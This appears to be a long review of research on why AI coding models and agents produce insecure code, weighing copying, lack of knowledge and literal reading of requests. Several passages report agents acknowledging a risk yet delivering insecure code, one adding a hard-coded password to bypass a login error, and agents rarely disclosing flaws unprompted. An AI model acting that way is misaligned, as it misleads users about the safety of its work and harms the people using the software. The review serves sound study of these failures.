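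Two of the 14 developers found security problems that the task had not pointed out. One noticed that a profile-editing function took the user's identity from the incoming request, so anybody could edit anybody else's profile. The other asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and it raised some that the developer had not thought of. The remaining 12 either did not review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities.

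Most of these developers rated their trust in AI between 4 and 7 out of 10, and one said he would not have accepted the same result at work. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Garousi, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026) cites an industry report with a similar pattern, in which 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-written code but fewer than half consistently checked it. General distrust evidently does not guarantee that people check a particular program. Bappy and colleagues had no comparison group and did not ask developers to rate the finished code, so it is unclear whether agents make people more overconfident than earlier assistants did.

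Records of real work suggest that human involvement may affect how secure the code is. *SWE-chat* (2026) reports that in 41% of cases, agents wrote more than 99% of the code that users saved to their projects. A scanner found new vulnerabilities in these "vibe-coded" changes, which people leave almost entirely to the agent, at about 3.8 times the rate for human-only changes and 3.2 times the rate for changes that people and agents wrote together. People may catch flaws when they take part, but the work they leave entirely to agents may also be different.

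Developers can also miss flaws that somebody has planted. Jost and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment in which Oh and colleagues gave some of 30 professional developers a tool that an attacker had tampered with. Those developers were more likely to write insecure code. A model that aimed only at approval could therefore often get it for insecure code. Researchers have found in other settings that training on human judgements can make models better at misleading the people who judge them.

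The experiments with ordinary assistants measured what people noticed, but none tested whether the model wrote different code depending on what the requester could check.

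## The view that models copy insecure code

The simplest explanation of hidden defects is that public code is full of unsafe patterns, and a language model trained to predict what usually comes next in such code reproduces them regardless of who asks for the code. If that fully explains the defects, the model would write the same login function for a security expert as for somebody who can't program.

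### Why copied flaws would mostly be hidden

The training material contains vulnerabilities. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) matched files from the Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models, against an archive that records how most public code has changed over time. The most heavily cleaned edition has about 87 million files. Of these, 19,944 had a later version that fixed a known vulnerability, so a model trained on this edition learns from the unfixed code.

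That is only about one file in 4,400. But the search could find a flaw only if someone had discovered it, entered it in the public list of known vulnerabilities, and mentioned its number when fixing it. A hobbyist's login page with a SQL injection hole would rarely meet all three conditions, so the true share is probably much higher. Jahanshahi and Mockus also acknowledge that they assume, without direct evidence, that these flaws make a model's output worse.

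Programmers also run their code before they publish it and fix the defects they notice, but they rarely notice a query that an attacker could exploit. Published code should therefore have few visible defects for each hidden one, and a model that imitated it faithfully would produce the same mix. Imitation alone would thus produce code that works but can be attacked, even though such code may look like the product of a model that aims only at approval.

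### Evidence from older and smaller models

OpenAI's researchers saw signs of imitation in Codex, the model behind the first version of Copilot. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), they gave it prompts containing subtly buggy code, along with an instruction to write correct code. Codex wrote more bugs after these prompts than after clean code. Since it could evidently do better, they concluded that it was misaligned, not merely unskilled. They thought it unlikely that the buggy prompts had simply confused the model, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code.

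Larger models wrote correct code more often overall, but the gap in correctness between buggy and clean prompts grew. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) explains this as unwanted imitation. Buggy code in the training data is probably followed by more buggy code, so a model that predicts better is more likely to continue a buggy prompt with more bugs. If the cause were a lack of skill, the gap should have shrunk as the models improved.

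Models can also stick to a common pattern when the code they are completing requires a different one. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) tested models on half-written programs with potential bugs planted in them. Four models correctly completed 41% to 55% of the clean versions but at most about 3% of the altered ones. They often continued the altered version the same way as the clean one, perhaps because that continuation was the usual one in their training data.

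*Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (Asare, Nagappan and Asokan, 2022) tested Copilot on 153 vulnerabilities from real C and C++ projects. The researchers deleted the flawed lines and everything after them, then let Copilot continue. It wrote the original flaw in 51 cases (33%) and the later fix in 39 (25%). In the other 63, its code matched neither, and the researchers did not check whether that code was secure.

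Copilot tended to repeat failures to check input, but for integer overflows, in which a number grows too large for the space reserved for it, it wrote the repair more often than the flaw. Asare and colleagues concluded that Copilot was not as bad as human developers. However, they had chosen every task from human mistakes, which makes the comparison unfair to people, as it is with SusVibes. In 66 cases Copilot's code matched the original flaw or repair exactly, so it may have seen some of these projects in training, though nobody could check because its training data was secret.

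In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) used small open models trained on the Stack v2, so they could check what was in the training data. They collected 16,899 one-line bugs from Java projects, with their fixes, and tested whether the data contained the bug, the fix, both or neither. Most are ordinary bugs rather than security flaws. They then had the models continue each program from just before the buggy line.

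The models wrote the buggy line more often than the fix in every group, and most often when the training data contained only the bug. Having only the fix in the training data helped very little. The buggy line was more common even for the 67% of pairs with neither version in the training data. Recitation can't explain that result, so the models must also have learned more general habits that lead them to make the same mistakes as the original programmers.

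It is uncertain whether seeing a bug in training makes a model more likely to write it. Bugs that were in the training data without their fixes had survived an average of 14,152 changes to the project, compared with 6,169 for all pairs of bugs and fixes. Such bugs may be unusually easy to make and hard to notice, in which case a model might write them without having seen them. To settle this, researchers have to change the code a model is trained on and keep everything else the same.

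### An experiment that changes only the surrounding code

Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested current coding agents at ETH Zurich in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*. They kept the models' training and the request the same and varied the code already in the project, which an agent can read before it writes its own.

Sun and colleagues used two sets of tasks. One set has 96 backend tasks, made up of 24 small web applications in four programming frameworks each. The agent writes the server side of an application, such as a service that stores text templates and fills them in. It works in a folder that holds up to five finished applications, which it doesn't need for the task. In one condition the finished applications are secure, in another they contain vulnerabilities that the new application could also have, such as SQL injection, and in a third there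 are none in the folder. Sun and colleagues tested every version of the finished applications to confirm that they all worked and differed only in security.

The other set has 20 pairs of tasks from five real C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg. For each task, the researchers removed a piece of code that had once contained a memory flaw and asked the agent to write the missing code. In one task of each pair, most of the similar code elsewhere in the project includes the necessary safety check, while in the other task most of it does not. To grade the result, they built the project and ran it on an input known to crash the vulnerable version.

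One pair of tasks comes from OpenSC, a program for smart cards. The agent has to add two bytes to the end of a file path, which is dangerous unless the code first checks that there is room. Another source file does nearly the same job for a different brand of card. GPT-5.6-Sol found that file in both tasks and copied its logic. The agent's code included the length check only in the task where that file had it. The attack failed in that task, and the program crashed in the other.

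The context gap is the difference between two functional-and-secure rates:

context gap = rate beside secure code − rate beside insecure code.

It would be close to zero if agents ignored the surrounding code.

The average gap for the backend tasks was 7.8 percentage points. The table shows each model's change from its score without neighbours. Some entries are differences between figures that Sun and colleagues report.

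| Model | Insecure neighbours | Secure neighbours | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | −4.5 | +1.4 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.1 | about +2.8 | about 4.9 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | −3.5 | +9.0 | 12.5 |

In the C and C++ tasks, the success rate was on average 35.4 percentage points higher beside secure code than beside insecure code. GPT-5.6-Sol had the widest gap, with 91% of its runs succeeding beside secure code and 42% beside insecure code. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the newest models in the experiment, were tested only on these tasks. All five models had gaps between 25 and 49 points, so the newest models also copied insecure code.

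The gap is probably larger here because the agent has to study the surrounding code to fill in what is missing, whereas it doesn't have to read the neighbouring code in the backend tasks. Task selection also widens the gap. The researchers started from 804 suitable vulnerabilities, found similar code elsewhere in the project for 253, reviewed about 50 of those by hand and kept 20. The 35-point gap therefore applies to places where a close template exists. Every condition included a template, so the results can't separate the harm done by bad examples from the help given by good ones. Any code that built successfully counted as functional in this set, even if it did the job badly.

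Agents seem to copy particular solutions to particular problems from neighbouring code, rather than pick up a general attitude to security. Flaws in that code made little consistent difference when they were of kinds that the new application could not have, and secure code for those kinds made little consistent difference either. Any kind of flaw should have lowered the agents' standards if they had concluded from it that security didn't matter in the project, and any secure code should have helped if it had worked as a general reminder. However, the researchers made this comparison only in the backend tasks, where the effects were small to begin with.

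Changing the instructions affected how much the agents copied but didn't stop them from copying. When told to follow the project's style, they took more from both good and bad examples. The harm to GLM-5.3 from insecure neighbouring code doubled to 9 points, and the gaps in the C and C++ tasks widened to between 39 and 55 points. A warning not to bring in bugs from existing code narrowed those gaps for every model. In the backend tasks, however, agents given this warning also benefited less from secure neighbouring code than agents told to follow the style. They apparently relied less on all existing code, without separating the good parts from the bad.

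A general security reminder raised GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate in the C and C++ tasks to 100% when the nearby code was secure, but only to 68% when it was insecure. The reminder narrowed the gap between the two settings more than the warning did for Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3, while the warning narrowed it more for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol. Gaps of 11 to 32 percentage points remained with either instruction.

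### How far to trust the agents' explanations

Sun and colleagues then returned to vulnerable programs that three of the models had written beside insecure C and C++ code. They asked the agent in one copy of each conversation whether its code contained any bugs, and in another copy why it had written the code this way, so neither answer could influence the other.

| Model | Identified its own flaw | Said it had followed similarly flawed code |
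|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.8% | 78.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.2% | 75.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 69.7% | 75.8% |
| Average | 69.9% | 76.5% |

The agents rarely mentioned the security flaws without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned of the flaw in its closing message for 11.8% of its vulnerable programs, and GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.3 never did.

The explanations need some caution because an agent generates them as new text based on the whole conversation, which includes a record of it opening a file with nearly identical code. "I followed that file" is therefore the obvious answer, whether or not it is true. The researchers classified the answers by hand but didn't test whether they were accurate.

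The experiment offers a rough check on the agents' own explanations. GPT-5.6-Sol failed in 58% of its runs beside insecure code and in 9% beside secure code, so about 84% of its failures (49 of 58) went away when the surrounding code was safe. That is close to the 76.5% of answers that mention copying, although GPT-5.6-Sol was not among the models questioned, and secure code may also have helped it avoid flaws it would otherwise have written. During the OpenSC task, before making the change, it also wrote that it was applying the neighbouring file's logic. Because that statement came first, it can't have been made up afterwards to fit the result, though it could still be incomplete.

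The agents' answers are therefore believable about what they copied, but much less informative about why they copied it without checking. "I followed the convention" would be a natural answer whether a model continues familiar patterns, reads the request narrowly, or has learned that graders like code to look consistent.

The answers to the question about bugs are easier to verify, because the agent had to name the specific flaw. But the researchers asked only about programs that had the flaw, so we don't know how often the agents would report it in safe code. The question also directs the agent's attention to bugs. The 69.9% figure shows that the agents could often find the flaw when asked, but they may not have noticed it while writing the code.

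### Flaws replayed from memory

The ETH Zurich experiment concerns code that the agent can read in the project. On LSCBench, Wu and colleagues also found signs that models copy code from their training data. Their security experts read 20 failed runs for each of the six models. GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the original project's code with its vulnerability, and occasionally made a strict check lenient. Claude Fable 5 reproduced code word for word more often than any other model. The agents could not have looked the code up, because they worked offline and the benchmark's builders had removed the project's history.

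In one task, a program for reading photo files follows references from one image to another. The specification doesn't define what should happen if an image has no references. GPT-5.6-Sol took the first reference without checking that there was one, as the original flawed code did, and its program crashed on the attacker's files. Five other models wrote code that handled this case safely, so the flaw can't have been very hard to avoid.

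The audit gives no count of replays, and the experts read only failed runs, so it can't show how often a model reproduces the repaired version from memory. Claude Fable 5 replayed the most but had the highest functional-and-secure rate of the six. Replays can be hard to recognise because a model may make the same mistake independently, as the small Java models apparently did.

Insecure code seems to influence agents even when they remember the original project. In the C and C++ tasks at ETH Zurich, GLM-5.3's reasoning included references to recalling the project's original code in 64% of runs, yet the model still wrote less secure code when the surrounding code was insecure.

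Copying might also explain why GPT-5.6-Sol did better on security when it rebuilt a larger part of a project. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to reproduce what was there before, while a larger job gives it more freedom. But on the 52 scenarios where all six models produced working code at every job size, the share of GLM-5.3's solutions that were secure fell from 29% to 21% as the job grew, so the explanation applies to some models at best.

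Another LSCBench task shows that an agent can create a vulnerability by copying something harmless. The agent has to restore a group of settings, including a password, in syft, a program that lists the components of a piece of software. All six models labelled the password field like the fields in neighbouring groups. This convention was safe for ordinary settings, but it caused syft to print the password in its reports. Copying explains the label, but the mistake was failing to treat a password differently, which could equally come from ignorance or from a narrow reading of the request.

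### What copying leaves unexplained

Copying explains well which flaw appears, but it is less clear why a model would copy a flaw it can recognise. One answer is that writing and reviewing are separate tasks for a model, and a request for code calls only for writing. People similarly make spelling mistakes that they would catch in proofreading.

In *GoodVibe*, Thang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that insecure defaults come from pretraining and that models know more about security than they apply. They asked six open models to judge whether code was secure, found the small group of internal units that most influenced these judgements, and retrained only those units on examples of secure code. In C++ and Java, the retrained models produced secure code up to 2.5 times as often. This shows that fairly light training can change the habit of writing insecure code, but it doesn't prove that the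 models already had the knowledge, because the examples may also have taught them something new.

Imitation doesn't easily explain why commercial models still write insecure code after the extensive training that follows pretraining. That training appears to deal well with visible defects. Public code includes plenty of unfinished and broken programs, yet five of the six models on LSCBench produced working code for about 90% of the tasks. Imitation explains why models would learn to write both broken and insecure code, but to explain why the first habit faded much more than the second, we have to look at what the later training rewarded. At least one developer, the Qwen team, included secure coding in its reinforcement learning.

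The copying view is also hard to refute with experiments that vary the wording of the prompt. If a security reminder leads to safer code, defenders of the view can say that careful code tends to follow comments about security in the training data. They can explain the effect of "follow the project's style" in the same way. It would be harder for them to explain a model that wrote safer code only where someone was going to check it.

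In about 30% of the vulnerable programs in the ETH Zurich study, the agents failed to identify the flaw even when asked to look for bugs. In those cases they may have lacked the knowledge to avoid the flaw, so the copying view need not explain why they didn't use that knowledge.

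## The view that models lack the knowledge or skill

If models leave security holes because they don't know how to avoid them, the holes are evidence of the models' ability rather than their aims, much as a junior programmer's mistakes would be.

Lack of knowledge can mean several things, however. To write the safe login function, a model has to know that typed text can change an SQL command. It also has to notice, while writing the query, that the name comes from a stranger. And it has to make the query safe without stopping people from logging in. An exam question about SQL injection tests whether a model knows the first of these when asked, but not whether it can do the other two.

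### Recognising flaws and writing them

*Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (Mou, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on both writing code and identifying vulnerabilities. The models completed 324 half-written programs, 54 of them from Pearce's Copilot scenarios and the rest more complex variants. They also judged whether each of 531 finished programs was vulnerable and, if so, which of 18 weaknesses it had. Models that were worse at naming the weakness also tended to write more vulnerable code, as we would expect if they lacked the knowledge to avoid the weaknesses.

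The link between naming weaknesses and writing secure code is fairly weak. Mou and colleagues give no coefficient, but their scores yield a rank correlation of about 0.4, where 1 would mean that the models rank in the same order on both tasks and 0 would mean no relation. With only 20 models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about 6% of the time. ChatGLM3-6B, a small Chinese model, named the right weakness least often (under 4% of the time) and Claude 3 Sonnet did so most often, yet 74% of each model's completions were secure.

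Mou and colleagues also conclude that most models write vulnerable code even though they detect it well. That would be evidence against the view that models lack the knowledge, but the detection test can't support the conclusion because about 90% of its programs (477 of 531) were vulnerable. A model that called every program vulnerable would score 94.64 on the paper's combined measure of missed flaws and false alarms, which is exactly what ChatGLM3-6B and one of the Qwen models scored.

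*SoK* (2026), a review of research on secure code generation, found that models' understanding of secure-coding principles correlated strongly with both how secure their code was and whether it worked. General ability could therefore also explain the correlation with security.

Teaching a model about vulnerabilities tests this view better than comparing models does. Mou and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, an old open model from Meta, on examples of secure code. Its score on a separate security benchmark, CyberSecEval, rose only from 23% to 26%. Exercises in spotting vulnerabilities brought it to 35%, so learning to recognise flaws seems to have helped the model avoid them. But when the researchers first trained the model on ordinary code, the same exercises left the score unchanged at 30%.

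The training on secure code made the model's completions safer, but its success at repairing other people's vulnerable programs fell from 43% to 25%. A model's habit of writing safe code can evidently improve while its skill at repairing unsafe code declines.

### Naming the exact weakness

The best evidence for a lack of skill comes from SusVibes. Zhao and colleagues wrote requests that didn't mention security, but the agent's standing instructions included a general reminder to consider it. With that reminder, 11.8% of Claude 4 Sonnet's solutions both worked and were secure. The researchers then told the agent which type of weakness each task was designed to expose. The share that both worked and were secure rose to 15.1%, while the share that worked, whether secure or not, fell from 57.0% to 55.4%.

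That is a gain of about six tasks out of 186, and roughly 73% of the working solutions were still vulnerable. If the agent had known how to deal with these weaknesses and just hadn't thought of them, the hint should have helped much more.

One task shows why a hint may not be enough. The agent had to write the function in the web framework Django that checks a password against its stored form. Its version returned immediately if an account had no usable password, so an attacker could time the responses and work out which usernames exist. The secure version runs a dummy check first, so that the response takes about as long as any other. An agent told to watch out for timing would still have to find the branch that returns too early.

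Zhao and colleagues also had the agent choose the likely weaknesses itself, from a list of all the types in the benchmark. It chose 7.2 types per task on average, although a typical task had only one. Even so, its choices covered 56% of the correct types when its solution worked but was insecure, and 67% when its solution worked and was secure. The agent often missed the risk, but in many of the insecure solutions it had chosen the right weakness and still not prevented it.

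Newer models still write insecure code. Endor Labs, a security vendor, runs an extended version of SusVibes. Its *Is AI Coding Safe?* lists Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 with 84.4% of tasks functional but only 7.8% secure. GPT-5.4 finished fewer tasks (62.6%) but had a higher secure rate (17.3%). A general lack of programming skill therefore can't be the main cause of the insecure code, though models could still lack the specific skill of defending a large program.

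### Looking for knowledge inside the model

A model's answers may understate what it has learned. Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, looked for knowledge of vulnerabilities in the model's internal state. As a language model reads a text, each of its layers represents every fragment as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that reads those numbers. Yu and colleagues built theirs like this:

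1. They took pairs of programs, one vulnerable and one repaired, covering nine types of weakness.
2. They fed each program to the model and recorded a layer's activations at the last fragment, a list *s* of about 3,000 numbers.
3. For each type of weakness, they trained a probe to compute *Ws + b*. This multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, giving one score for "vulnerable" and one for "secure". The higher score is the probe's verdict. Training adjusts only the weights *W* and the constants *b*, and leaves the model itself unchanged.
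4. They repeated this for every layer and kept the probe that fitted best.
5. They tested the probes on programs held back from the training.

A probe can do little computation of its own, so it should succeed only if the activations already differ between secure and vulnerable code. For comparison, Yu and colleagues described the weakness to the models, gave them four examples, and asked whether each program was vulnerable. Half the programs were vulnerable, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

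| Model | Right when asked | Right with a linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 51% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 49% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 40% | 82% |

These small models contained information about vulnerabilities that they couldn't express when prompted, but that doesn't show they could use it. Each probe also learned from roughly 50 to 150 labelled programs, far more than the four examples in the prompt. And a repaired program usually contains an extra check, so a probe might detect checks rather than vulnerabilities.

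Yu and colleagues went on to change the activations while the model was writing, which tests whether the information affects the code. Their simplest correction, Δ, is the average activation for secure programs minus the average for vulnerable ones. Whenever a probe judges the current state to be vulnerable, the method replaces

*s* with *s + α(t)Δ*,

where *α(t)* shrinks as the program gets longer, because the corrections would otherwise build up and garble the output. On the 7B model, this raised the share of code that the scanner CodeQL found secure from 76.8% to 84.0%, and a more elaborate correction raised it to 85.7%. The model also did slightly better on a general programming test.

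The other two models gained only about a percentage point. Pushing the activations the opposite way should have made the code less secure, but with one type of correction, the 7B model's share of secure code rose to 80.4%. So the probes had not found a direction in the activations that simply controls how secure the code is. The experiment gives some evidence of unused knowledge in one model and very little in the others.

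### Telling the model which risk matters

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, tested for unused knowledge without looking inside the model. Their system, BRACE, has a language model list the weaknesses likely to arise in a task. BRACE then adds the official descriptions and advice from MITRE's catalogue to the request, and the model under test writes the code. In the main experiments, one fixed model did the risk analysis for all the others, so those models were not working from their own analysis.

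Xu and colleagues tested six commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. When given only the task, the models wrote safe code 21.8% of the time on average. A general security reminder raised that to 84.3%, and BRACE raised it to 95.4%. The reminder didn't include any instructions for writing safe code, so a lack of knowledge can explain only a small part of the failures on these tasks.

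The results for four smaller open models, with between 4 and 14 billion parameters, are more informative because Xu and colleagues varied what the models received:

| Added to the task | Safe code |
|---|---|
| General security reminder | 33.9% |
| Randomly chosen weaknesses, with advice | 44.2% |
| Request to check and repair its own draft | 54.9% |
| Names of the relevant weaknesses only | 88.0% |
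| BRACE (relevant weaknesses, with advice) | 91.2% |

Giving the small models only the names of weaknesses worked nearly as well as giving them names and advice, so they mostly knew how to defend against a weakness once they knew which one to expect. They were much worse at working out which weaknesses to expect, as the result for checking their own drafts shows. Where Xu and colleagues name the model that analysed the risks, it is Google's Gemma 4 31B, which is larger than any of the four. BRACE therefore supplied something these models lacked, even if it wasn't knowledge of the defences.

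The test exaggerates the effect because some of its tasks are explicit requests for something dangerous. One is to write a C++ program that uses `strcpy`, a function that doesn't check lengths, to copy the text "This is a long string" into a space for ten characters. A model that follows this request literally writes unsafe code. The BRACE version is safe because it copies only what fits, but it prints "This is a", which may not be what the requester wanted.

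A small language model trained on the same collection of tasks classified the code as safe or unsafe, and nobody checked whether the code worked. Xu and colleagues labelled 142 of the generated Python programs by hand, and the classifier's results matched their labels for 84% of those programs.

BRACE helped less on benchmarks that run the code. On Peng and colleagues' CWEval, six open models produced functional and secure code for 49.7% of the tasks in at least one of ten attempts. A reminder raised this to 61.9% and BRACE to 69.6%. On BaxBench, which asks for complete server applications, Gemma 4 31B's rate of functional and secure solutions rose from 33.8% to 37.3% with a reminder and 42.2% with BRACE, while its functional rate fell from 65.9% to 62.0%. These results and the small effect of hints on SusVibes suggest that naming the danger helps most when the program is short and the defence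 is standard.

### Better reviewers than writers

*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) compared how five models write code with how they review it. Many of the flaws in the models' code were integer overflows. For example, a C program may reserve memory for *n* numbers by multiplying *n* by the size of each. If *n* is big enough, the result overflows and wraps round to a small value, so the program reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it. Blain and Noiseux used a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, to find an *n* that triggers the flaw.

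Blain and Noiseux gave 89 of these programs back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models identified 70 (78.7%) as vulnerable. In a separate run, they told the models to follow good security practice while writing, and specifically to guard against integer overflow. The share of vulnerable programs fell by only four points, from 64.8% to 60.8%, and memory allocation hardly improved.

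The 78.7% score suggests that the models could recognise the flaw but didn't avoid it even when told to, though the score is probably too high. The review included no safe programs, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%. Mistral Large flagged all 17 of its programs and may have done this. Sun and colleagues' agents had to name the specific flaw and scored 69.9%, which is the more trustworthy figure.

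The four-point effect is also doubtful as a general estimate. Blain and Noiseux founded the company that makes the detection tool, and six other tools together flagged only 7.6% of the same programs. The other tools may be missing real flaws, as Blain and Noiseux argue, but the pair's own solver lets *n* take any value. It can therefore report an overflow that the rest of a real program would prevent, and a reminder can't do much to help code pass such a strict test.

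In July 2026, Ilya Kabanov of the research organisation The Weather Report published a study of four newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and two versions of Google's Gemini (3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro). Checkmarx, a company that sells application security, initiated and funded the study. According to *Capability Without Security*, Checkmarx's page presenting the report, The Weather Report kept full control over the design and conclusions. Kabanov reran CyberSecEval, which uses short pieces of code, and SusVibes.

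*AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the models produced working code for 83% to 95% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 24% to 36%. (Checkmarx gives the second range as a share of the working code, which would make the results slightly worse.) In one of the tests, the model that produced working code most often was the least secure.

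Kabanov also tried several ways of improving security. On SusVibes, telling the models to follow best practice added one to eight points. Having them first write a threat model, a list of possible attacks and defences, raised the functional-and-secure rate to between 43% and 49%. A security review afterwards brought it to between 47% and 56%, although the extra steps used four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone.

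The models wrote the threat models themselves, so they received no new facts about security. The improvement must have come from knowledge they already had and didn't normally apply. Even with both steps, about half of the tasks still failed. Lagonsin describes several cases in which a model named the right defence in its plan and then left it out of the code.

### Two hundred deployed applications

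Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, counted vulnerabilities in real applications rather than benchmarks. They collected 9,041 open-source applications that people had built almost entirely with the coding agents Claude Code and Lovable, and took a random sample of 200 that were live on the internet. AI auditors searched the code, another agent tested their findings, and two of the researchers had to agree that each remaining flaw was exploitable. They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities across 182 of the 200 applications (91%), and about two thirds of the vulnerabilities were of high or critical severity.

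The researchers then read the code, its history and its comments to work out how each flaw had arisen, and sorted the causes into three groups:

- Memory defects (13.5%) occur when an agent loses track of a security task. One login page had a comment saying to add password verification later. Nobody did, so the live site let people in without checking their passwords.
- Objective defects (23.1%) occur when an agent puts a working result ahead of security. In one application, the agent got round a login error by adding a second login route with a fixed password.
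- Knowledge defects (63.4%) occur when the agent or the user fails to recognise a security requirement.

The knowledge label covers much more than ignorance, so the last figure doesn't show that ignorance is the main cause. Most knowledge defects (658 of 752) broke what Deng and colleagues call hidden security rules, which are necessary for safety but missing from the request, such as storing passwords only in scrambled form. For these defects, the label means that the user didn't mention the rule and the code didn't follow it, whether or not the agent knew the rule. Only 13 flaws, such as a call to an encryption function that doesn't exist, clearly came from a false technical belief.

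A follow-up experiment gets closer to what the agents knew. Deng and colleagues chose 70 of the flaws, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent for the same feature again. They compared a standard setup, in which GPT-5.6 Terra received a short request, with seven others that each changed one thing. They ran every combination three times. These are the most informative results:

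| Change to the standard setup | All flaws that came back | Knowledge defects that came back |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 20.0% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 39.5% | 43.3% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26.2% | 25.6% |
| Detailed technical request | 45.7% | 42.2% |
| Request for a self-check | 23.8% | 21.1% |
| Written security guidance for the agent | 11.9% | 6.7% |
| Request for code "ready for production" | 11.0% | 7.8% |

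The weaker model reintroduced knowledge defects about twice as often as the standard one, which fits a lack of knowledge. But the words "ready for production" cut the rate for the same kind of defect from 20.0% to 7.8%, even though they contain no security information. In most of those cases, the agent must have had the knowledge it needed. The detailed technical request raised the rate to 42.2%, although it took no knowledge away from the model. Deng and colleagues think the agent followed the specification more literally and relied less on its own judgement about security.

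Whether an agent writes secure code also depends partly on chance. In 22% of the combinations of flaw and setup, three runs under identical conditions produced both secure and insecure code. An agent that writes the secure version in some runs must have at least some knowledge of it.

Across all setups, the flaw came back in 434 of 1,680 runs. Deng and colleagues read the agents' working notes for these runs and found that in 90 of them (20.7%), the agent explicitly acknowledged the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway, often adding a warning, a comment or a recommendation instead of a fix. In those 90 runs, we know that the agent noticed the danger while writing. The other 344 are harder to interpret, because an agent may notice a risk without writing it down.

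The audit also shows that 2026 models are good at finding serious flaws in existing code. The auditors were Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and GitHub Copilot, running GPT-5.3-Codex. Two security researchers independently reviewed 20 of the applications and found nothing that the auditing process had missed. The process also found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a web application with a maintained list of them. Claude Code had built some of the applications in the sample, so the same product was finding the kinds of flaws it had helped to create.

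This makes ignorance an unlikely explanation for the common flaws in current models' code. But the auditors had detailed security instructions, a finished program to examine and no other task. An agent building a login page has to spot the same dangers without being told to look for them, and while the code is still changing. The auditors also raised many false alarms, since the researchers confirmed only 1,186 of 2,125 distinct findings.

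### Making code safe without breaking it

Even a model that notices a weakness may not be able to remove it cleanly. Mou and colleagues gave 20 models vulnerable programs and told them which weakness to repair. The best, Claude 3 Sonnet, removed it from 66% of the programs, and the worst from 24%. These models are old, but the newer ones in Kabanov's study had a related problem. When Kabanov set them to reason harder, security didn't improve and the number of working solutions halved.

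On SusVibes, extra attention to security also made solutions less likely to work. When Claude 4 Sonnet chose the likely weaknesses before writing code, the share of its solutions that worked fell from 57% to 50%. Some insecure solutions became secure, but some that had been both functional and secure stopped working. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent concentrated on the risks and neglected ordinary requirements and unusual cases.

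Some of these failures may reflect the tests more than the models' skill. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) tested a system that picks out the security requirements relevant to each task and gives them to the model. On the DualGauge benchmark, the share of tasks where the code passed every security test rose from 44.1% to 78.0%. The share where it passed both the security and the functional tests did not rise significantly, mostly because the stricter code failed functional tests that assumed values the task had never stated. Knowing more about security can't prevent that kind of failure, because the model is missing information about what the requester wants.

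## The view that models do only what was asked

On this view, a model treats the request as a complete description of the job, so a model that can write a safe login function may still write an unsafe one because the request didn't mention attackers.

*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* distinguishes capability failures, where the model can't build a protection, from specification failures, where it could have built the protection but didn't infer that the task required it. When the request doesn't mention security, both kinds of failure lower a benchmark score by the same amount.

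### The literal request and the informed one

The literal request is what the person wrote, and the informed request is what they would have asked for if they had understood the risk. Both login functions meet the literal request, but only the safe one meets the informed request, since nobody who knew about the attack would want strangers to be able to get into Alice's account.

A model could work out the informed request in this case, because the safe version has no downside for the requester. This is often harder, because a one-sentence request may not show how much is at stake. A clinic's booking page, for example, needs protections that a birthday quiz doesn't. Organisations that plan security in advance decide how much protection an application needs before programming starts. The security manual tested in *Applying Security by Design* sorts applications into three levels by how exposed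 they are, how sensitive their data is and how much damage a failure would do. The level determines which requirements apply.

A model that guesses too strictly can break the software. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) asks models for complete server applications, tests whether they work, and then attacks them with expert-written exploits. The manual's author ran 28 of these tasks with Claude Opus 4.5. When the request included the manual's requirements, the share of working applications that withstood every attack rose from 65% to 86%, but the number of working applications fell from 26 to 21.

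With the requirements added, the model failed six tasks that it had solved without them, four because its code was stricter than the task. One application required passwords of at least eight characters, but the functional test used `pass1`. Another would not start because the benchmark's secret key had only 11 characters. Overall, 18 applications were both functional and secure, compared with 17 without the requirements.

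Keeping to the literal request avoids this kind of trouble, and users rarely give the model more information. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,214 real English conversations from 2023 and 2024 in which a scanner had flagged ChatGPT's code. A classifier found only six follow-up messages about secure coding. A user may not mention security because it doesn't matter for the program, or because they don't know that it does. The model can't tell which from the silence alone.

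### Warnings that nobody asked for

A model that is unsure whether to add a protection can still mention the risk. Even a strict reading of the request allows a warning, because a warning doesn't change the requested code.

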